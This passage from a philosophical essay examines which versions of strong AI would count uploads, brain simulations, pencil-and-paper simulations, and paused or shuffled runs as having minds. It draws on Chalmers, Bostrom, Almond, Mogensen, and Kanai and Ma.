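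The weights still need a justification. In the 2009 discussion, the reader loqi told Almond that he couldn't see how universal realisation led to any statistics. If every interpretation produces a real mind, that alone is no reason to expect a simple one. Moravec's example of numbers doesn't help, because we come across 5 so often due to how people count and measure things. He also compares the set of all worlds to a library of every possible book, but such a library need not have more copies of the simpler books.

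So the measure has to be an additional law about minds, and supporters of the extreme version must decide what it does. If it determines how real a mind is, then most of the rock's minds are almost completely unreal, and the extreme version implies nearly the same thing about them as a restriction on mappings would. It also has the same difficulties with clocks and with the choice of language. Almond has the advantage of avoiding a sudden boundary between minds that exist and minds that don't. But an arbitrary choice of weights is as good a reason to reject a measure as an arbitrary cut-off is to reject a restriction.

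Alternatively, the measure might affect only what we should expect, which is how Almond uses it. In that case, the disordered minds exist as fully as ours. Those that remember an orderly past could use the same measure to predict an orderly future, but they would be wrong. Supporters of the extreme version would have to explain why we should trust a rule that fails for so many minds in our position.

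Egan thinks something else must be going on, because our universe is more coherent than the dust theory requires, but he doesn't appeal to a measure. He says he has never been able to make his dissatisfaction with the theory precise. He wrote the end of the novel to dramatise it, with the inhabitants of two artificial worlds struggling over which is the primary reality.

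## What each version implies for uploads and simulations

An upload would be a program that reproduces a particular person's brain processes on a computer. If strong AI is true and a computer runs that program, the upload has a mind. Whether the computer runs it depends on which mappings from physical states to program states are admissible, so people who agree on whether a rock runs a program can still disagree about uploads. Most people who expect uploads to be conscious rely on an argument about replacing a brain one neuron at a time, rather than on a definition of implementation.

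### Replacing neurons with chips

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers imagined having a headache at a basketball game while watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. Someone replaces his neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the neurons did, until only chips remain. He called the final system Robot. Every system in the series has the same functional organisation, down to the level of single neurons.

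"Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the qualities of experience, such as how red looks. The fading qualia argument starts by supposing that Robot has none:

1. Every system between Chalmers and Robot has his functional organisation, so it behaves and makes judgements as he does.
2. If Robot has no experience, then experience either stops suddenly at one replacement or fades over many.
3. It is implausible that a single chip could switch off a whole field of experience, because no known law of nature has a jump like that.
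4. It is also implausible that experience fades while the system's judgements stay the same.
5. So Robot probably has experience.

The fourth step concerns a system halfway along the series, which Chalmers calls Joe. Where Chalmers sees bright red and hears a crowd roar, Joe might see pale pink and hear a distant rumble. But Joe says that the colours are vivid, and he believes it too, if beliefs depend on functional organisation. He would be conscious and rational, but wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. Chalmers argues that we have no reason to think a conscious, rational being would misjudge its own experiences so badly, though he doesn't claim that this is impossible. He gives a further argument, "dancing qualia", that Robot's experiences would also be the same as his own.

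*Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* reports the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's objection that people who doubt that silicon can be conscious have no reason to trust what a half-silicon person says. This is true, but Chalmers's point holds even if Joe's reports are inaccurate, because the doubter still has to accept a conscious person who is hopelessly mistaken about his own mind. The post's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that neurons also communicate with chemicals, so a chip would have to detect them, work out their effects and release new ones. Another neuron might be the only device able to do all this.

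Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, suggests that Joe's experience neither fades nor suddenly stops. Suppose seeing the game just is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain. The pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, but it becomes less clear that the system is still a brain. There might then be no fact about whether Joe has the original experience or none, although he definitely doesn't have a pale pink one. Mogensen admits these assumptions are controversial. His reply also requires borderline cases of having a mind, which many people find as hard to imagine as Joe.

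### From chips to a program

Even if the argument works, its conclusion is about Robot, which has about 100 billion chips that all work at once and signal directly to one another. In an ordinary computer, a processor fetches numbers from memory, does a calculation and stores the result. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) makes this difference look small by having the devices that replace the neurons send their work to a computer by radio. He then argues that consciousness depends only on organisation. He expects a good enough simulation of a conscious system to be conscious, just as a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

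That follows only if the simulation has the right organisation and doesn't merely describe it. In an online comment on the 2024 version of Mogensen's *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, a reader pointed out that a central loop drives every change in a simulated brain, whereas a biological neuron responds to whatever is happening around it. The reader thought this might matter, but didn't consider it decisive.

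The three-bit counter shows the difference on a small scale. The levers move together, but a simple processor has to update b0, b1 and b2 one at a time. Suppose the count is 1, so the memory holds 001. If the processor changes b0 first, the old value is gone when it reaches b1, and the memory ends up holding 000. The processor gets the right answer, 010, if it updates b2 first, then b1, then b0. The memory then holds 001, 011 and 010 after the three updates, so it briefly holds 3 on the way from 1 to 2.

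A mapping can skip that moment, just as the light switch mapping skipped the strip's movement, so the processor may well run the counter. But it doesn't duplicate the levers the way Robot duplicates a brain. We could try to extend Chalmers's argument by moving the chips' work onto a shared processor, one chip at a time. If sharing a processor leaves the functional organisation unchanged, his argument already covers the result. If it changes the organisation, we can no longer assume that the person's beliefs stay the same, and step 4 fails.

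### A brain simulation on an ordinary computer

The causal version of strong AI, which uses Chalmers's or Mallah's conditions, probably implies that the simulation has a mind. If we change the number stored for one neuron, the numbers for the neurons it connects to will change at the next step. The processor can carry this influence, because the counterfactual condition doesn't require it to travel directly. Chalmers also requires a separate region of memory for each neuron, which is harder to meet if the computer keeps moving its data.

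The answer is more clearly yes under the complexity-based version. A program normally stores the numbers for its simulated neurons in an orderly list, so a short rule can find them all without doing any of the simulation's computation.

In their 2026 paper on simulated brains, Kanai and Ma leave the question open. They prove that if consciousness depends on a system's intrinsic causal organisation, and a simulation has the same organisation as a brain, then it has the same conscious properties. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. A file that lists a brain's connections doesn't have the same organisation, because nothing happens in it. An ordinary computer running a simulation might or might not, depending on its hardware and software. The main consequence is that critics need to name the structure that a simulation lacks, rather than just say that a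 simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet.

Supporters of integrated information theory do name a structure, which is a system's pattern of causes and effects. Findlay and colleagues argue that a computer can reproduce everything another system does without reproducing its experience, because the computer's hardware has a different pattern. Kanai and Ma reply that treating the hardware's elements as the relevant parts is itself a choice made from outside the system. They concede that the outcome also depends on whether the theory is right that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail.

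### How detailed the simulation must be

*Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* separates two claims about uploads. The theoretical claim is that a simulation accurate down to the atoms would have the same experience as the brain. The practical claim is that a coarser simulation would too, if it ran at the brain's speed on a computer that fits on the Earth's surface. The post rejects both. Against the practical claim, it argues that brains have no separate level of software, because neuron firing depends on fine biological details such as the paths of chemicals and the state of the mitochondria. The author's confidence that running a program explains consciousness had fallen from about 80% to about 30%.

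Chalmers requires only enough detail to determine a system's behavioural dispositions, and thinks the level of neurons is probably enough. Kanai and Ma say the detail needed depends on how stable experience is. If small differences in organisation produce only small differences in experience, an approximate upload has approximately the right experience. They express this as d_Q ≤ L × d_K, where d_K is the difference in organisation, d_Q is the difference in experience and L is a fixed number. If L were 2 and the organisation differed by 0.01 units, the experience could differ by at most 0.02. But nobody knows how to measure either difference, or whether such an L exists.

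This dispute matters more for people who want to be uploaded than for whether strong AI is true. The post acknowledges that its arguments are much weaker against the claim that a coarse simulation would have *some* experience, and strong AI requires only that some program be sufficient for a mind. A rough copy of your brain might run such a program without having your experiences.

### The same simulation with pencil and paper

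A computer's work consists of arithmetic, which a person can do by hand. Suppose a clerk with unlimited paper simulates a woman called Simone, including the sound of a voice asking whether she is conscious. Even at one second per neuron, updating her 100 billion neurons once would take about 3,200 years. Simulating one second of her life, with an update every millisecond, would take about 3.2 million years. Eventually, the clerk's numbers for her mouth muscles would describe the movements for saying "yes".

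Many people who would believe a computer's "yes" don't believe this one. Someone who used Simone's case to argue against conscious uploads later said the argument was probably mistaken and rested on incredulity. This seems right. Chalmers makes a similar point about a brain made of water pipes. It is hard to see how the pipes could produce experience, but it is just as hard to see how 100 billion neurons could, and they do. As in the Chinese room, the clerk need not share or understand anything Simone feels.

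On the causal version, Simone has a mind if the clerk is reliable, because the numbers on the page determine what the clerk writes next, and a different number would have led to a different result. But an error rate of one in a million would produce 100,000 mistakes in every update. Real brains are noisy too, so a few errors may not matter, but the causal version doesn't specify how many are too many. On the complexity-based version, the answer is again yes, because we can read Simone's state by finding the latest entry for each neuron.

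For Kanai and Ma, the answer might depend on whether the clerk erases each number and writes the new one in its place, or starts a fresh sheet each time. A clerk who erases is like their two-bit machine with registers, since we could hold one neuron's value fixed by gluing a number to the page. With fresh sheets, the clerk is more like their long circuit, and we'd have to interfere with every sheet. It would be surprising if Simone's mind depended on this difference, but anyone who thinks persistent parts matter has to take the possibility seriously.

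### Pausing, slowing and reordering

If we pause an upload for a year, its memory keeps the last state, which causes the next one as usual when the run resumes. The upload doesn't notice, because nothing about the pause enters its memory. On the causal version, the interrupted run has the same structure as an uninterrupted one. Anyone who thinks experience needs activity will say the upload has no experience during the pause, but such a gap isn't so strange. Mogensen notes that ordinary consciousness may come in separate frames with gaps between them, and that nobody would be there to notice the gaps.

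Slowing is similar, if the upload's surroundings slow down too. An upload that takes an hour to have one second of experience can't catch a real ball, but it can catch a simulated ball that is slowed by the same amount. Kanai and Ma accept that pausing raises questions about continuity, but don't think it prevents a simulation from having the right organisation. They add that if continuous timing or a steady flow of energy turns out to matter for consciousness, the simulation must reproduce that too.

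Reordering is a harder case. Suppose we run Simone's day once and record her state at noon. On Monday we rerun her afternoon from that record, and on Tuesday we rerun her morning. Within each half, every state causes the next, so the causal version implies a mind on both days. On Monday, Simone remembers a morning that we won't rerun until Tuesday. By Mallah's definition these are two runs, and strong AI doesn't determine whether they add up to one continuous experience.

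If we instead record every moment and display them in shuffled order, no displayed state causes another. The display is a replay, like the replayed brains that respond to nothing, and the causal and intrinsic versions give no reason to think it has a mind. Under the complexity-based version, the answer depends on whether we use a cutoff or a weight. We can put 1,000 shuffled moments back in order with a list of about 8,500 bits. That is tiny next to a description of a brain, so the mapping could fall within a cutoff on length, but a weight of 2^-L would be divided by more than 10^2,500. Playing the moments backwards requires a much shorter instruction. If that instruction took three bits, a backwards Simone would have an eighth of the original's weight. The dust theory is much more extreme, because it sets no limit on the length of the list needed to reassemble the scattered moments.

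The table assumes that each case uses a program sufficient for a mind. As before, "no verdict" doesn't rule out a mind.

| Case | Causal version | Complexity-based version | Intrinsic version | Extreme version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chip for every neuron | has a mind | has a mind | has a mind if the chips keep the relevant structure | has a mind |
| ordinary computer | has a mind if its memory regions qualify | has a mind | open | has a mind |
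| pencil and paper | has a mind if the clerk is reliable | has a mind | open, may depend on overwriting | has a mind |
| paused or slowed run | same as a normal run | same as a normal run | same, unless timing matters | has a mind |
| afternoon run before morning | a mind in each half | has a mind | same as a normal run for each half | has a mind |
| shuffled replay | no verdict | may pass a length limit, but has almost no weight | no verdict | has a mind |
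| computer switched off | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict | has a mind |

### How many minds

The table doesn't show how many minds there are. If a scan leaves the original brain intact, the result is one biological person and one upload. Chalmers calls them BioDave and DigiDave, and says it is natural to think that Dave survived as BioDave. He is unsure whether Dave would survive as DigiDave if the scan destroyed the original brain. This is a question about personal identity, and accepting strong AI doesn't settle it.

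In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or one. He called the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and defended Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain. In an infinite universe, every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere, so under Unification nothing we did could cause any pain.

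Unification would also make evidence useless in such a universe. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. A few observers somewhere will measure 3.1 because their instruments fail. We trust our own reading because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. But if identical experiences count only once, there may be just as many experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7.

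Bostrom then asked exactly when one mind becomes two. In his example, a computer with thick copper wires runs a conscious program. We pick a plane along the middle of each wire that no current happens to cross, slide a thin sheet of insulation into it, do the same for every other component, and pull the halves apart. This leaves two computers and, according to Duplication, two experiences. Pulling apart halves that are already independent shouldn't matter, so Bostrom concluded that the second experience appears when the insulation goes in. Until then, current could have crossed from one half to the other to get around a blockage.

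This counts against Maudlin's principle that experience depends only on activity. No current crosses the plane before or after the insulation goes in, so the activity stays the same, but the number of experiences doubles. A defender of the principle could say that the thick wires supported two experiences from the start. But we could have divided them into three or a hundred layers instead, and it is hard to see why two would be the right number.

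Bostrom thinks that if we insulate one component at a time, the second experience appears in pieces, once a large enough part of the computer works independently for long enough. Suppose instead that each logic gate gives the right output only 99% of the time. A run of 1,000 operations will then be perfect about once in 23,000 attempts, and it is unclear whether the computer ran the program even on that perfect run. As the gates become less reliable, the computer becomes more like the levers that count correctly by lucky coin tosses. Bostrom sees no point at which the experience could suddenly vanish, so he proposes that its quantity falls smoothly. A computer might produce 0.85 of an experience, with the same character as a whole one. He says that 0.3 units of pain is less than one unit in the same sense that one person's pain is less than the same pain in two people.

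He also uses this idea against the fading qualia argument. Joe's experience might shrink in quantity without becoming pale or muffled, so he wouldn't be wrong about what it is like. Mogensen objects that if the quantity never reaches zero, Robot is conscious, and if it does, an experience that had kept its full character disappears at the last step. But if the quantity falls evenly, that step isn't a sudden loss, because the last replacement removes only about one part in 100 billion of the original amount.

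### A billion red balls and one blue

Paul Almond used a simpler case in the discussion under steven0461's post. A billion identical simulations of you are about to open a box and see a red ball, and one other simulation is about to see a blue ball. Each runs on a separate computer. You know you are one of them, but not which. Almond thought you should expect to see red.

Some people answer that identical copies count as one, so the chances are equal. Almond replied that this makes the answer far too sensitive to small differences. If a speck of dust looked slightly different in each of the billion simulations, they would no longer be identical, and the chance of red would jump from one half to nearly one. He also doubted that the copies are ever exactly the same. One computer might store a digit at 11.964 volts and another at 11.985, and if we included the voltages, we could describe them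 as running slightly different programs.

The reader loqi was not persuaded. Since the copies have the same experience until the box opens, loqi identified with all of them and expected to see both colours. Almond then asked what you should think if somebody was about to switch off 90% of the identical machines. He thought this might matter a lot to you, while loqi thought it would only leave fewer copies to find. Bostrom's arguments support Almond's view, because switching off copies reduces the amount of experience even if it doesn't change what any experience is like.

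### What the extreme version costs

On the extreme version, the number of computers we build doesn't affect which minds exist. Suppose engineers make a computer from a tonne of sand and run Simone on it. By Putnam's theorem, the sand already ran her program under some mapping, so they haven't added a mind. If they later delete her, the switched-off computer still matches the rest of her program under another mapping, so they haven't removed one either. Bostrom's objection to Unification applies here even if we accept Duplication, since we again have no influence over which experiences occur.

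Putnam's theorem doesn't cover programs with physically fixed inputs and outputs, so an upload with a camera and a robot body can do things that the sand can't. But under the extreme version, a mind needs only the internal states, so the body doesn't add a mind. Supporters can reply that a computer gives Simone more measure than the sand did. Creating and deleting uploads might then matter, but only because of the measure, which supporters still have to justify.

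The extreme version also undermines Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument. He reasoned that an advanced civilisation could run huge numbers of simulations of people like us. If civilisations do so, and simulated people are conscious, most people with experiences like ours are simulated. With 1,000 simulated people for each original one, your chance of being simulated would be 1,000 in 1,001. *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism* argues that such arguments assume without defence that minds don't depend on what they are made of.

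The extreme version accepts that assumption, but it also implies that every rock contains all the minds a civilisation could simulate, whether or not anyone builds a computer. The number of simulations therefore has no bearing on your chance of being in one, and if every mind counts equally, you are far more likely to be in a rock. The argument also fails if an intrinsic account excludes ordinary computers, because a civilisation could then run a trillion simulations on them without producing any observers.

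### What restrictions cost

Restrictions avoid these results, but they allow two uploads to behave identically when only one has the structure required for a mind. Suppose a company speeds up an upload by storing the results of repeated calculations. If the program stores only the results of small steps inside each simulated neuron, the neurons still affect one another as before. If it stores the whole brain's response to common situations, it sometimes looks up an answer instead of simulating the neurons. On the causal and intrinsic versions, the upload may lose the right structure at those moments, although it will still say that it feels fine.

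If weights depend on complexity, even a change in how the computer arranges its memory could change an upload's weight. Suppose the weight is 2^-L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest mapping. An update that made this mapping 20 bits longer would cut the weight to about a millionth of its previous value, although the upload would think and act as before. On Almond's view, the upload would feel no different, but it should have been very surprised to find itself running on the updated computer.

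Nobody could detect such a loss by talking to the upload. Chalmers predicts that people with partly uploaded friends and relatives will soon stop doubting that uploads are conscious, but this would happen just as quickly if the uploads had no experience. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* ends with the worry that our descendants might fill the universe with simulations they wrongly believe to be conscious. If a restriction is too strict, people might instead delete conscious uploads because the uploads' memory isn't ordered the way the restriction requires.
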